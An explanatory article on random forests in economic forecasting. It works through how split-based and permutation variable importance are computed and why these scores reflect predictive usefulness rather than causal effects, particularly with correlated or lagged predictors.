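# Variable importance in random forests for economic forecasting, and why it measures predictive usefulness rather than causation

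## Random forests and the questions asked of an economic forecast

A random forest forecasts a quantity by averaging the forecasts of many decision trees, each of which sorts past observations into groups using a series of yes-or-no conditions. Leo Breiman set out the method in *Random Forests* (2001), and economists now use it to forecast inflation, the rate at which consumer prices rise. Software for random forests also produces variable importance scores, which rank the inputs by how much each helped the forecast. Economists sometimes publish these rankings under titles about the "drivers" of inflation, which readers can easily take to mean causes.

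People use models of inflation to answer two different questions. They may want to know what inflation will be, given what we can observe today, or what it would be if somebody changed something, for instance if the central bank raised its interest rate by a percentage point. The econometrician Francis Diebold, in *Machine Learning vs Econometrics I* (2016), calls the answers non-causal and causal prediction. Non-causal prediction means making the best guess of a new case's outcome from its known characteristics, while causal prediction means guessing how much an intervention will change the outcome. Machine learning, which includes random forests, concentrates on non-causal prediction.

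Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, illustrate the difference with two decisions about rain. Somebody who sees clouds and wonders whether to carry an umbrella needs only a forecast. A policymaker who is facing a drought and thinking of paying for a rain dance needs to know whether rain dances bring rain. One equation covers both decisions. Write $V(a, y)$ for the payoff from action $a$ when the outcome is $y$. Then

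$$\frac{dV}{da} = \frac{\partial V}{\partial a} + \frac{\partial V}{\partial y}\cdot\frac{\partial y}{\partial a}$$

The direct benefit of the action, $\partial V/\partial a$, depends on $y$, so the decision-maker has to forecast $y$. A forecast of $y$ does not provide the effect of the action on the outcome, $\partial y/\partial a$. Carrying an umbrella does not affect whether it rains, so $\partial y/\partial a$ is zero and a forecast is enough. A rain dance has no direct benefit, so the decision depends on its effect on rain, $\partial y/\partial a$. A household choosing between an ordinary savings bond and an inflation-linked one needs only a forecast, because its choice does not affect national inflation. A central bank setting its interest rate needs both a forecast of inflation and an estimate of how the new rate will change it.

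The *causal effect* of a variable is how much the outcome would change if someone intervened to set the variable to a different value. A *common cause*, or confounder, is a third factor that affects both the predictor and the outcome. For example, clouds bring rain and also lead people to carry umbrellas, so counting umbrellas is a fairly good way to forecast rain. Handing out more umbrellas would not make it rain, so their causal effect on rain is zero.

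### Setting up an inflation forecast

The quantity to forecast is the target, and the variables that the model uses to forecast it are the predictors. The forecast horizon is the distance in time between the latest information and the date of the target. Medeiros, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2019), in *Forecasting Inflation in a Data-Rich Environment*, took monthly US consumer price inflation as their target, with data from January 1960 to December 2015. They started from 122 monthly series on output, employment, housing, interest rates, prices and the like, and added four summary factors that condense those series. With four lags of each, plus four past values of inflation itself, they had (122 + 4) × 4 + 4 = 508 potential predictors. For each horizon $h$ from one to twelve months they estimated a separate rule:

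$$\pi_{t+h} = G_h(x_t) + u_{t+h}$$

Here $\pi_{t+h}$ is inflation $h$ months after month $t$, $x_t$ is the list of predictor values available in month $t$, $G_h$ is the unknown rule and $u_{t+h}$ is the error.

A flexible enough model can fit the past almost perfectly by memorising it, so forecasters use held-out testing, which judges a model on observations not used to build it. Medeiros and colleagues tested on the months from January 1990 to December 2015, estimating the model for each forecast only on earlier months.

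The usual score is the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared gap between forecast and outcome. Its square root, the RMSE, is in the same units as the target. Three forecasts that miss by 1, 1 and 4 percentage points have an MSE of (1 + 1 + 16)/3 = 6 and an RMSE of about 2.4. The RMSE exceeds the average miss of 2 points because squaring gives large misses more weight. Medeiros and colleagues therefore also report measures that use absolute errors, to confirm that a few large misses do not explain their results.

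### Growing one regression tree

A regression tree is a decision tree whose target is a number. Six invented quarters are enough to show how the computer builds one.

| Quarter | Expected inflation (%) | Oil price change (%) | Inflation a year later (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | −10 | 1 |
| B | 1.6 | +20 | 2 |
| C | 1.8 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 2.0 | +30 | 2 |
| E | 3.0 | +5 | 5 |
| F | 3.5 | +40 | 7 |

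With no tree at all, the best single forecast is the average of the six outcomes, 3%, and its MSE is 5. The computer now looks for one predictor and one threshold that cut the quarters into two groups, with each group forecasting its own average. Kohlscheen (2021), in *What does machine learning say about the drivers of inflation?*, writes the split rule as a choice of predictor $k$ and threshold $t_k$ that minimises the size-weighted MSE of the two groups:

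$$\frac{S_A \cdot MSE(S_A) + S_B \cdot MSE(S_B)}{S}$$

where $S_A$ and $S_B$ are the numbers of observations in the groups and $S$ is their total.

The computer tries every threshold on every predictor. Cutting at an expected inflation rate of 2.5% puts four quarters on the low side, with an average of 1.5% and an MSE of 0.25, and two on the high side, with an average of 6% and an MSE of 1. The size-weighted MSE is (4 × 0.25 + 2 × 1)/6 = 0.5. The best cut on the oil price, at a rise of 35%, only gets the error down to 1.8. So the tree splits on expected inflation, and the MSE falls by 4.5. (Split-based importance, one of the two common scores, adds up reductions of this kind.)

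The algorithm then repeats this search within each group. The next split among the high-expectation quarters might use the oil price, in which case oil would matter for the forecast only when expected inflation is high, without anyone having specified that interaction in advance. Splitting continues until it reaches a stopping rule. Kohlscheen does not split groups of fewer than ten observations, while Medeiros and colleagues let their trees grow until each final group holds only five. The forecast for a new quarter is the average of past outcomes in the final group whose conditions it meets.

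A single tree is easy to read, but people read too much into it. In his essay *Statistical Modeling* (2001), Breiman recalls showing Colorado judges a tree he had built to study delay in criminal trials. One split separated District N, where cases took longer. A judge remarked, "I knew those guys in District N were dragging their feet," but the split did not show why cases there took longer. Athey and Imbens (2019) caution in *Machine Learning Methods Economists Should Know About* that a predictor strongly linked to the outcome may be missing from a tree because the tree split on a close correlate instead. In the invented quarters, for example, the first split falls on oil if the column for expected inflation is deleted.

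Trees are also fragile. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues, in *How is Machine Learning Useful for Macroeconomic Forecasting?* (2020), describe the fitting process as unstable and prone to overfitting, meaning that it tends to fit quirks of the sample that will not recur. Breiman found that removing a random 2–3% of the data could produce a quite different tree with almost the same test error.

### From a tree to a forest

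Breiman's remedy was to grow many trees, use two sources of randomness to make them differ, and average their forecasts. First, the computer grows each tree on $n$ observations drawn at random with replacement from the original $n$, so some observations appear several times and others never. Second, it searches only a random subset of the predictors at each split, so a strong predictor cannot take the top split in every tree. Medeiros and colleagues averaged 500 trees and searched a third of their 508 predictors (about 169) at each split. Since their data are a time series, they resampled blocks of consecutive months instead of single months.

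Breiman proved why the differences matter. Provided that each tree is right on average, the errors obey

$$MSE_{forest} \le \bar{\rho} \cdot MSE_{tree}$$

where $MSE_{tree}$ is the average error of the individual trees and $\bar{\rho}$ is the correlation between the errors of different trees. If single trees have an MSE of 4 and the correlation is 0.5, the forest's MSE is at most 2. Smaller random subsets lower the correlation but make each tree worse, and the best size is a compromise. Adding trees does no harm, because the forest's error settles towards a limit. It soon stops helping, though. In Kohlscheen's inflation data most of the gain came with the first ten trees, and going from 100 trees to 1,000 lowered the held-out RMSE by just 0.9%.

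Resampling leaves a given observation out of a tree's sample with probability $(1 - 1/n)^n$, or about 37% for large $n$. The observations left out are the tree's *out-of-bag data*, which the computer can use to test that tree. To estimate the error of the whole forest, the computer forecasts each observation using only the trees that left it out. Breiman cited evidence that this estimate is as accurate as one from a separate test set as large as the training data.

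Economic time series need more care because out-of-bag observations are scattered through the sample, so a tree is often trained on data from both before and after the date it is forecasting. Kohlscheen's main exercise, which predicts current-quarter inflation for 20 advanced economies, tests the model on a random third of the observations in this way. His observations are monthly but measure price changes over three months, so the changes for neighbouring months overlap by two months, and a month in the test data usually has a very similar neighbour in the training data. This makes the task easier than forecasting the future, and the measured error probably understates the error the model would make in real forecasts. Kohlscheen treats this exercise as a test of model fit and forecasts inflation six and twelve months ahead separately.

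### Why economists took to forests, and what they gave up

One attraction of random forests was that they can handle many predictors. Medeiros and colleagues had about 350 months of data for each of their forecasts for the 1990s, too few for an ordinary regression with 508 coefficients to have a unique solution. A forest considers predictors one at a time and, as Athey and Imbens point out, mostly ignores the useless ones.

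Forests also handle nonlinear relations, and Medeiros and colleagues give economic reasons to expect them. A rise in employment may push prices up more when few workers are idle. Firms unsure of the future put off hiring that is costly to reverse, so a cut in interest rates may have less effect when uncertainty is high. Central banks also have trouble cutting rates below zero.

Random forests also need little tuning. When Kohlscheen varied the minimum group size for a split from 4 to 30 observations in a 1,000-tree forest, the held-out RMSE moved only from 0.565 to 0.575.

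Athey and Imbens note that random forests are inefficient at capturing linear effects and tend to be biased at the edges of the data. Since every forecast is an average of past outcomes, a forest cannot forecast inflation above the highest rate in its training data. Medeiros and colleagues found forests the most accurate of the methods they tested, but *Deep-π* (Montes-Galdón, 2026) reports that a later replication found a smaller advantage in Canada and poor forecasts in the United States in 2020–2022.

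The larger drawback of forests was that they were hard to interpret. In *Statistical Modeling* Breiman gave single trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and gave forests an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability. Nobody can read 500 trees, each with dozens of splits, and say what the forecast depends on. That is awkward for a central bank that has to explain its view of inflation in public. Breiman had already called a forest "impenetrable" in *Random Forests*. In the same passage he proposed permutation importance, which shuffles one variable's values in the out-of-bag data and records how much the error rises. Kohlscheen's ranking of inflation predictors uses split-based importance, which is calculated differently, though both are called "variable importance".

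Either kind of score makes a forest easier to describe, but the forest is still a forecasting model. The computer scientist Judea Pearl made a related point on the blog Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice (2020), after rereading Breiman's essay nearly twenty years later. He had once thought that Breiman's two cultures of statistics were descriptive and causal modelling. He now saw both as styles of description, one that is interpretable and one that is not, with trees and forests in the second group.

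Economists do not always keep prediction separate from causation. *An Interpretable Machine Learning Approach in Predicting Inflation Using Payments System Data* (2025), a study of Indonesia, ranks predictors by Shapley values, which divide each forecast among the predictors. It concludes that such tools together provide "a more accurate causal inference", but urges readers to check the results against economic theory. Montes-Galdón, an economist at the European Central Bank, also uses Shapley values, to attribute movements in trend inflation to groups of indicators. He warns that these groups "are not structural shocks". Employment, for example, reflects both the supply of labour and the demand for it.

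## How the importance scores are calculated

The term "variable importance" refers to two scores calculated in different ways from the same forest. Split-based importance is a by-product of growing the trees. Permutation importance requires shuffling a variable's values and making another round of forecasts with the finished trees. Eight invented quarters of data are enough to work out both scores by hand.

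| Quarters | Expected inflation | Oil price change | Inflation a year later (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | low | low | 1 |
| 3 and 4 | low | high | 2 |
| 5 and 6 | high | low | 3 |
| 7 and 8 | high | high | 6 |

Inflation averages 3%, so without a tree the MSE is (4 + 1 + 0 + 9)/4 = 3.5. A tree that splits on both predictors separates the four kinds of quarter and forecasts all eight perfectly. The predictors interact, with inflation one point higher under high oil when expectations are low and three points higher when expectations are high. For simplicity, the example builds and scores trees on the same eight quarters, without resampling. Real forests resample, and permutation importance usually uses out-of-bag data.

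### Adding up error reductions at splits

The algorithm already calculates the MSE before and after every split as it grows a tree. To get split-based importance, it assigns each reduction in MSE to the predictor used for the split, weighted by the share of observations that reached the split. It then adds up each predictor's weighted reductions within a tree and averages the totals over all trees.

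In the formula from scikit-learn's *RandomForestRegressor*, the manual page for a widely used Python library, the weighted reduction at a split $t$ is

$$\Delta(t) = \frac{N_t}{N}\left(MSE_t - \frac{N_L}{N_t}MSE_L - \frac{N_R}{N_t}MSE_R\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of observations in the tree, $N_t$ is the number that reached the split, and $L$ and $R$ are the two groups it creates. The split-based importance of predictor $j$ in a forest of $B$ trees is then

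$$SI_j = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\;\sum_{t\,\in\,T_b(j)}\Delta(t)$$

where $T_b(j)$ is the set of splits in tree $b$ that use predictor $j$. The weight $N_t/N$ means that a split at the top of a tree, which affects every forecast, counts for more than an equally sharp split among a handful of observations near the bottom.

Two different trees can sort the eight quarters perfectly. One splits on expectations first and the other on oil first.

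| Tree | Split | Quarters reaching it | MSE before | MSE after | Weighted reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expectations first | Expectations | all 8 | 3.5 | 1.25 | 2.25 |
| | Oil | 4 with low expectations | 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 |
| | Oil | 4 with high expectations | 2.25 | 0 | 1.125 |
| Oil first | Oil | all 8 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| | Expectations | 4 with low oil | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| | Expectations | 4 with high oil | 4 | 0 | 2.0 |

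In the tree that starts with expectations, expectations score 2.25 and oil scores 0.125 + 1.125 = 1.25. In the tree that starts with oil, expectations score 0.5 + 2.0 = 2.5 and oil scores 1.0. The scores differ even though the two trees make identical forecasts.

The difference of 0.25 comes from the interaction between expectations and oil. Knowing expectations alone reduces the error by 2.25 and knowing oil alone reduces it by 1.0, but removing the remaining 0.25 requires knowing both. The algorithm adds that 0.25 to the importance score of whichever predictor the tree split on second.

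If the computer searches a random subset of the predictors at each split, some trees start with expectations and others with oil. If half start with each, the average importance scores are 2.375 for expectations and 1.125 for oil. If the computer searches both predictors at every split, every tree starts with expectations, because that cut removes more error, and the scores are 2.25 and 1.25. This tuning choice changes the importance scores here even though it doesn't change the forecasts.

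### Shuffling a predictor's values

The shuffling method comes from Breiman's *Random Forests* (2001), which does not define a split-based score. Breiman was classifying cases, so he measured error as the percentage that the forest misclassified. After each shuffle, the trees voted on the class of every out-of-bag observation, and he reported the increase in the error rate as a percentage of the original out-of-bag rate.

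One random forest predicted whether each of 435 members of the US Congress was a Republican or a Democrat from their votes on 16 issues. Shuffling the votes on the fourth issue tripled its error. A new forest that used only that vote misclassified 4.3% of members, about the same as the forest that used all 16.

For a numeric target such as inflation, the usual version works tree by tree. Breiman, Cutler and colleagues (2024), in *Breiman and Cutlers Random Forests for Classification and Regression*, the manual for the R package randomForest, set out these steps:

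1. Run each tree's out-of-bag observations through the tree and record the MSE.
2. Shuffle the values of one predictor among those observations, leaving everything else in place.
3. Run the altered observations through the same tree and record the MSE again.
4. Average the rise in MSE over all the trees, then repeat for the next predictor.

As a formula,

$$PI_j = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\left(MSE_b^{(j)} - MSE_b\right)$$

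where $MSE_b$ is the out-of-bag error of tree $b$ and $MSE_b^{(j)}$ is its error on the same observations after shuffling predictor $j$. The computer does not rebuild the tree. The shuffled column keeps the same average and spread, but a quarter's value no longer has anything to do with that quarter's inflation or with its other predictors.

Here is one possible shuffle of the expectations column in the eight-quarter example.

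| Quarter | Oil | Actual expectations | Shuffled expectations | Inflation | Forecast after shuffle | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | low | low | high | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | low | low | low | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | high | low | low | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | high | low | high | 2 | 6 | 16 |
| 5 | low | high | low | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 6 | low | high | high | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 7 | high | high | high | 6 | 6 | 0 |
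| 8 | high | high | low | 6 | 2 | 16 |

The squared errors sum to 40, so the MSE rises from 0 to 5. Other shuffles raise it by anywhere from 0, when every quarter gets back the same kind of value it had, to 10, when every quarter gets the wrong one. On average, half the quarters get the wrong value. A wrong value moves the forecast by 2 points when oil is low and by 4 when it is high, so the expected rise is ½ × (4 + 16)/2 = 5. For oil, a wrong value moves the forecast by 1 point or by 3, so the expected rise is ½ × (1 + 9)/2 = 2.5. Both kinds of tree give the same permutation scores, because the scores depend only on the forecasts.

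The result of a single shuffle depends partly on chance, so software either averages over many trees or repeats the shuffle. The scores also depend on the historical sample, since different data would have produced different trees. Redrawing the data many times and recalculating the scores each time can show how much they vary from sample to sample. *Opening the Black Box* (Attolico, 2025), a thesis on estimating Singapore's current GDP growth from about seventy variables, does this with blocks of consecutive quarters and reports 95% intervals for the scores of the ten highest-scoring predictors.

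An MSE of 5 is worse than the 3.5 that comes from ignoring both predictors and forecasting 3% every time, because the tree still relies fully on expectations when they are false. It forecasts 6% for a quarter in which inflation was 2%, a miss of 4 percentage points, whereas a forecast of 3% would miss by 1. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) prove that, for squared errors and a model that forecasts perfectly, as in this example, permutation importance equals the average squared change in the forecast when a random value replaces the predictor's true one. If the predictors are independent of one another, as they are here, this average is twice the variance that would remain in the forecast if we knew every other predictor but not this one.

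If we delete the expectations column in the example and rebuild the tree on oil alone, the MSE is 2.5, half the 5 we got from shuffling expectations. If we delete oil and rebuild, it is 1.25, half the 2.5 from shuffling oil. The rise in error after rebuilding the model without a predictor is called *drop-and-refit importance*. It ranks the predictors in the same order as shuffling here, but shuffling measures how much the error rises when the existing model is given misleading values of a predictor.

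### What common software returns

The label "variable importance" on a chart does not identify the calculation used. A citation of Breiman's 2001 paper does not either, since economists cite it for the random forest method itself. The software's default is often a better guide.

| Software | Score by default | Scale | How to get the permutation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn (Python) | split-based | shares that sum to 1 | a separate function, run on the finished forest |
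| randomForest (R) | split-based | fall in the sum of squared errors | ask for it when growing the forest |
| ranger (R) | none | none | choose "permutation" when growing the forest |

When an economist fits a forest with Python's scikit-learn library and plots the built-in importances, the plot shows split-based scores computed from the training data, according to the library's user guide, *Ensembles*. The changes listed in scikit-learn's *Version 1.9* (2026) do not alter that calculation.

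In randomForest, the same function can return either score. For split-based importance, the package uses the sum of squared errors instead of the mean, which multiplies every score by the number of observations. The scores of 2.25 and 1.25 from the tree that starts with expectations would appear as 18 and 10. The ranking is the same, but the raw scores are not comparable with those from a package that uses the mean.

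The package also rescales permutation importance by default, dividing each predictor's average rise in error by the standard deviation of the rises across trees. This can change the ranking. Suppose shuffling expectations raises the error by 2.0 on average with a standard deviation of 2.0, and shuffling oil raises it by 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Expectations have the larger effect on the error, but oil gets the higher rescaled score, 2 compared with 1, because its rise varies less across trees.

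Users of ranger have to choose between "impurity", a corrected version of it, and "permutation", according to the manual on the R Project site. Impurity means how mixed the outcomes in a group are. When the target is a class, ranger measures it with the Gini index, which reflects how evenly the classes are mixed. For a numeric target, it uses the variance of the outcomes. People often call all split-based scores "Gini importance", even for inflation forecasts, which don't involve the Gini index.

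The scikit-learn library has a separate shuffling function that tests the whole forest instead of each tree. Scikit-learn's *Permutation feature importance* explains that the function shuffles a column, makes new forecasts with the complete forest and compares the scores. The user can supply either the training data or a held-out set, so a paper that reports this score should say which it used. The code in Debian's *_permutation_importance.py* shuffles each column five times by default.

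The user can also choose the function's measure of accuracy. For a forest that forecasts a number, the default is $R^2$, the share of the outcome's variance that the forecasts account for. In the eight-quarter example, shuffling expectations lowers $R^2$ from 1 to 1 − 5/3.5, or about −0.43, so the score is 1.43 instead of 5.

### What the scores add up to, and why they have no direction

Split-based scores add up to the training error that the trees removed, so each score can be read as a predictor's share of that reduction. In the example, 2.25 + 1.25 and 2.5 + 1.0 both equal 3.5, the whole of the original MSE. The shares depend on the order of the splits because the interaction's 0.25 goes to one predictor or the other.

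Permutation scores do not add up to the error removed. The example's scores of 5 and 2.5 sum to 7.5, more than twice the MSE that the tree eliminated. The same happens with real data in the scikit-learn guide, where a linear model fitted to medical data on diabetes has an $R^2$ of 0.356 on held-out patients. The four scores clearly above zero are 0.204, 0.176, 0.088 and 0.056. They sum to 0.524, about one and a half times the model's $R^2$, so they can't be read as portions of its accuracy. Each score measures the effect of permuting one predictor while all the others stay intact, and these effects overlap.

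Neither score shows whether a predictor goes with higher or lower inflation. If we swap the labels "high" and "low" in the oil column of the example, inflation is lower when oil is high, but every score stays the same. Permutation scores are sometimes negative, but this only means that the forecasts happened to improve a little after the shuffle, as they can when the predictor is useless.

To see a direction, forecasters use a different tool, the partial dependence plot. Breiman and colleagues define it as the average forecast when every observation has the same value $v$ for the predictor of interest and keeps its own values for the rest:

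$$PD_j(v) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat{y}(v, z_i)$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the forest's forecast, $j$ is the predictor of interest and $z_i$ holds observation $i$'s own values of all the other predictors. If we set expectations to low in all eight quarters, the average forecast is 1.5%, and if we set them to high it is 4.5%, so the plot would rise by three percentage points. This calculation changes only the model's inputs, so the result describes the model's forecasts and not the effect of changing expectations in the economy.

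### Rescaling to 100 per cent

Published charts often rescale importance scores to sum to 1 or 100 per cent, as scikit-learn does automatically. In the tree that starts with expectations, 2.25 and 1.25 become 64% and 36%. The 64% is expectations' share of the error that the trees removed, not their share of inflation, and the rescaled chart no longer shows how much error was removed in total.

Suppose the two quarters in each pair differ, with inflation three points above the old figure in one and three points below it in the other. Both quarters have the same predictor values, so the tree cannot separate them. The MSE before splitting is now 3.5 + 9 = 12.5, and the tree still removes 3.5 of it. Expectations still score 2.25 and oil 1.25, so the chart still shows 64% and 36%. But the forecasts, which were perfect in the original example, now account for 28% of the variance in inflation, and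 a typical forecast is wrong by three percentage points.

An importance ranking needs a measure of the model's accuracy beside it because, as scikit-learn's guide to permutation importance notes, a predictor that scores low in a bad model may be very important in a good one. A convenient measure for a forest is the out-of-bag $R^2$, which is one minus the ratio of the out-of-bag MSE to the variance of the outcome. *A random forest based approach for predicting spreads in the primary catastrophe bond market* (Makariou, Barrieu and Chen, 2020) reports that its forest explained 93% of the variation in the interest premium on these bonds, which insurers sell to cover natural disasters, while linear regression explained 47%. With accuracy that high, it is useful to know which predictors the forest used.

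Rescaling the scores to shares also makes it harder to compare two periods. Suppose expectations reduce the error by 2.25 in both decades, while oil reduces it by 1.25 in the first and 2.75 in the second. The share for expectations falls from 64% to 45%, although they help the forecast as much as before.

Kohlscheen plotted the split-based scores for inflation without rescaling them, on an axis that runs to 0.0025. In a robustness check with shallower trees, which stop splitting groups of fewer than thirty observations, the axis runs to 0.006. Shallower trees remove less training error, so plain totals would have been smaller. The software probably divides the totals by something, such as the number of splits. Readers can compare bars within either chart, but comparing bars between the two means little.

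### Scores for groups of predictors and for lags

Economists often want one score for a category, such as "energy prices", rather than a score for each series in it. With split-based importance, they can add the members' scores. With permutation importance, they need to shuffle all the group's columns in the same order, so that the group's values from any one quarter stay together. In the example, shuffling expectations and oil together gives an expected rise in error of 7, while their separate scores sum to 7.5 because the interaction counts towards both predictors.

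The gap can be much larger, and in the other direction, when the members of a group carry the same information. Breiman considered two identical variables. The trees pick each about equally often, so the two get equal scores, yet adding the second to a model that already has the first does not improve accuracy. Suppose the eight-quarter data included an exact copy of the expectations column, and half the trees used each version. Shuffling one version would disturb only half the trees. Scoring tree by tree gives each version 2.5. Scoring the complete forest, as scikit-learn does, gives each only 1.25, because the undisturbed trees halve the error in the average forecast. Shuffling the two versions together gives 5 by either method, the same as the original column's score.

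Breiman saw something similar in data on diabetes. When he ranked the variables by shuffling, variable 2 came first, variable 8 second and variable 6 third. He then grew new forests with only some of the variables. Variable 2 alone gave an error of 29.7%, against 23.1% with all the variables. Adding variable 8 lowered the error only to 29.4%, while adding variable 6 instead lowered it to 26.4%. He explained that variable 8 carried some of the same information as variable 2. Choosing the two top-ranked variables would therefore have given worse predictions than choosing variables 2 and 6.

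In economic data, the most common groups of related columns are lags of the same series. A forest treats each lag as a separate column with its own score, even though last month's oil price and the price from two months ago belong to the same series. Suppose the four lags of the oil price have split-based scores of 4, 3, 3 and 2, and a survey of expected inflation enters once, with a score of 8. Expected inflation then ranks first among columns, well ahead of any oil lag, but oil ranks first among series, with a total of 12. Both rankings are correct, so a chart should state which one it shows. The trees also have more chances to pick a series with more columns, so it helps to give every series the same number of lags before comparing totals.

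Permutation scores should be calculated by shuffling all the lags of a series together. If only last month's oil price is shuffled, the forecast may barely get worse, because the price from two months ago is still available and usually similar. Shuffling the four lags as a block removes the recent history of oil prices all at once and avoids creating price histories with unrealistic jumps.

Inflation this quarter is usually close to inflation last quarter, and many other economic series behave the same way, so the target's past values often score near the top. Landowska, Kłopotek and colleagues (2025), in *GDP-GFCF Dynamics Across Global Economies*, used forests to study investment in developed and emerging economies. The previous value of investment was the dominant predictor, and GDP growth ranked lower than their regressions had suggested. They concluded that investment follows its own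 past path more than short-term changes in GDP. GDP growth could also rank lower because last year's investment already reflects last year's GDP growth, along with everything else that affected firms' plans, which leaves GDP growth less to add. When a forest includes the target's past values, a low score for another predictor means only that it adds little beyond the target's own history.

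## What proofs and simulations show about the scores

Researchers prove what value an importance score approaches as the sample grows, called its large-sample target. They also simulate data from a rule they chose, so they know which predictors matter and can check whether the scores agree. Both methods show that the scores work well when the predictors are unrelated to one another but can mislead when they are correlated, as economic series usually are.

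### The target of permutation importance

The *total Sobol index* of a predictor is the share of the outcome's variance that a model can no longer explain without that predictor. It includes variance that the predictor explains only in combination with others. The result of Borgonovo and colleagues in the previous section implies that permutation importance is twice the lost variance if the predictors are independent and the model forecasts perfectly. The factor of two arises because permuting a predictor removes its true values from the forecast and also adds the variation of false ones.

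Bénard, Da Veiga and Scornet (2021), in *MDA for random forests*, proved that the score approaches the same value for a forest trained on noisy data as for one that forecasts perfectly, as long as the trees come ever closer to the true rule as the sample grows. They also found that this value depends on the software. Scores from the shuffling functions in scikit-learn and ranger approach twice the variance that the predictor accounts for. The R package randomForestSRC offers a version that shuffles the column separately for each tree and averages the trees' forecasts before measuring the error. The shuffled values mostly cancel out in the average, so this score approaches the variance itself.

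The proof assumes that the observations are independent draws and that any combination of predictor values within their ranges can occur. Monthly economic data meet neither condition. Inflation this month depends on inflation last month, and a month with 10% expected inflation and 1% actual inflation is very unlikely.

### A predictor and its exact copy

Suppose inflation equals a single predictor $x$, with mean 0 and variance 1, and a forest has learned this exactly. After we shuffle $x$, the forecast for each month is some other month's value $x'$. The mean squared error (MSE) is then the variance of $x' - x$, which is 1 + 1 = 2. If we instead delete $x$ and refit, the forest can only forecast the average, and the MSE rises by 1.

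If we add a copy of $x$ as a second column, and half the trees use $x$ while half use the copy, the forest's forecast is the average of the two columns, which is still perfect. Shuffling $x$ turns the forecast into $(x' + x)/2$, which misses by $(x' - x)/2$, so the MSE rises by 2/4 = 0.5. The copy also scores 0.5. If we delete either column and refit, the forest uses the other one and the error does not rise.

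| Score | $x$ alone | $x$ when the data include a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation, complete forest (scikit-learn) | 2 | 0.5 |
| Permutation, tree by tree (ranger) | 2 | 1 |
| Permutation, separate shuffles, averaged forecasts (randomForestSRC) | 1 | 0.25 |
| Split-based | 1 | 0.5 |
| Drop-and-refit | 1 | 0 |

The relation between $x$ and inflation is the same in both columns of the table, so a low score can mean that a predictor is redundant. Even a predictor that forecasts inflation perfectly can have a drop-and-refit importance of zero.

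Economists often include several measures of nearly the same thing, such as the inflation expected by households, by professional forecasters and by bond traders. If the forest uses $k$ identical columns equally, shuffling one of them changes only $1/k$ of the forecast, so each column scores $2/k^2$ when we test the complete forest. With four columns, each scores 0.125. An oil price that is unrelated to these columns and accounts for a tenth as much of the variance of inflation as the four together would score 0.2 and rank first. Shuffling the four columns as a block gives them a joint score of 2.

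### Correlated predictors

Predictors are more often correlated than identical. Suppose inflation is the sum of expected inflation and wage growth, two variables with variance 1 and correlation 0.9. In a forest that has learned this rule, shuffling expected inflation raises the MSE by 2, as it would if the two predictors were uncorrelated. But dropping expected inflation and refitting the forest raises the MSE by only 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, because wage growth predicts expected inflation quite well.

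Bénard and colleagues proved that permutation importance estimates the sum of three parts, which in this example are 0.19, 1 and 0.81. The 0.19 is the explained variance lost when the model is refitted without expectations. The 1 is the variance that expectations would explain if they were unrelated to wage growth. The 0.81 arises because shuffling shifts the average forecast for a given level of wage growth. This third part is zero when predictors are independent and grows as they become more dependent, and the researchers found no clear interpretation for it.

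Whether 2 or 0.19 is the better number depends on the purpose. A short list of predictors that forecasts well needs only one of the pair, and 0.19 reflects that. Both should be kept if the aim is to find every variable in the rule for further study with experts, and Bénard and colleagues consider permutation importance quite suitable for this when the effects of the predictors simply add together.

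Permutation importance is unsuitable for either purpose when the predictors are correlated and also interact. In one simulation, the outcome was 1.5 times the product of predictors 1 and 2 when another predictor, the switch, was positive, and the product of predictors 4 and 5 when the switch was negative, plus noise in both cases. The correlation was 0.9 between predictors 1 and 2 and 0.6 between predictors 4 and 5. The true total Sobol indices are 0.47 for the switch, 0.10 each for predictors 4 and 5, and 0.07 each for predictors 1 and 2. A forest of 300 trees trained on 3,000 observations gave permutation scores, rescaled to be comparable with these indices, of 0.37 for the switch, about 0.10 for predictors 4 and 5, and 0.24 for predictors 1 and 2. The scores ranked predictors 1 and 2 well above 4 and 5, although dropping either 1 or 2 would reduce forecast accuracy less than dropping either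 4 or 5.

### The target of split-based importance

Split-based importance has a clear target in fewer situations than permutation importance does. Scornet (2020), in *Trees, forests, and impurity-based variable importance in regression*, proved that if the predictors are independent and their effects add up, each predictor's score approaches the variance of its own contribution to the outcome as the sample grows. Permutation importance approaches twice that variance, so in large samples the two scores rank the predictors the same way.

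The proof requires trees that stop splitting while their groups are still large. A tree that splits until each group holds one observation also fits the noise in the training data, and the resulting reductions in error count toward the predictors' scores. The scores then add up to the predictable variance plus the whole variance of the noise. If the predictable part of inflation has a variance of 1 and the noise has a variance of 3, the scores add up to 4. Scornet concludes that nobody should use split-based scores from fully grown trees. Stopping at groups of five observations, as Medeiros and colleagues did for inflation, reduces the problem, but the scores still include about a fifth of the noise variance, and probably more because the algorithm chooses the splits that fit best.

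With interactions, only the sum of the scores has a definite target, because each predictor's share depends on the order of the splits.

Correlation has the same effect even when there are no interactions. Scornet analysed an outcome that is the sum, with equal weights, of three predictors, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. When the first two have a correlation of 0.75 and the third is unrelated to them, the scores of the first two always add up to about 0.29. In one tree the first can score 0.27 and the second 0.02, and in another tree these scores can be reversed. Averaging over many trees gives each about 0.15, while the third predictor scores 0.08. The correlated predictors score higher because a split on one also separates high from low values of the other, so it removes more error. The third predictor would need more than twice the weight of the others before a tree split on it first.

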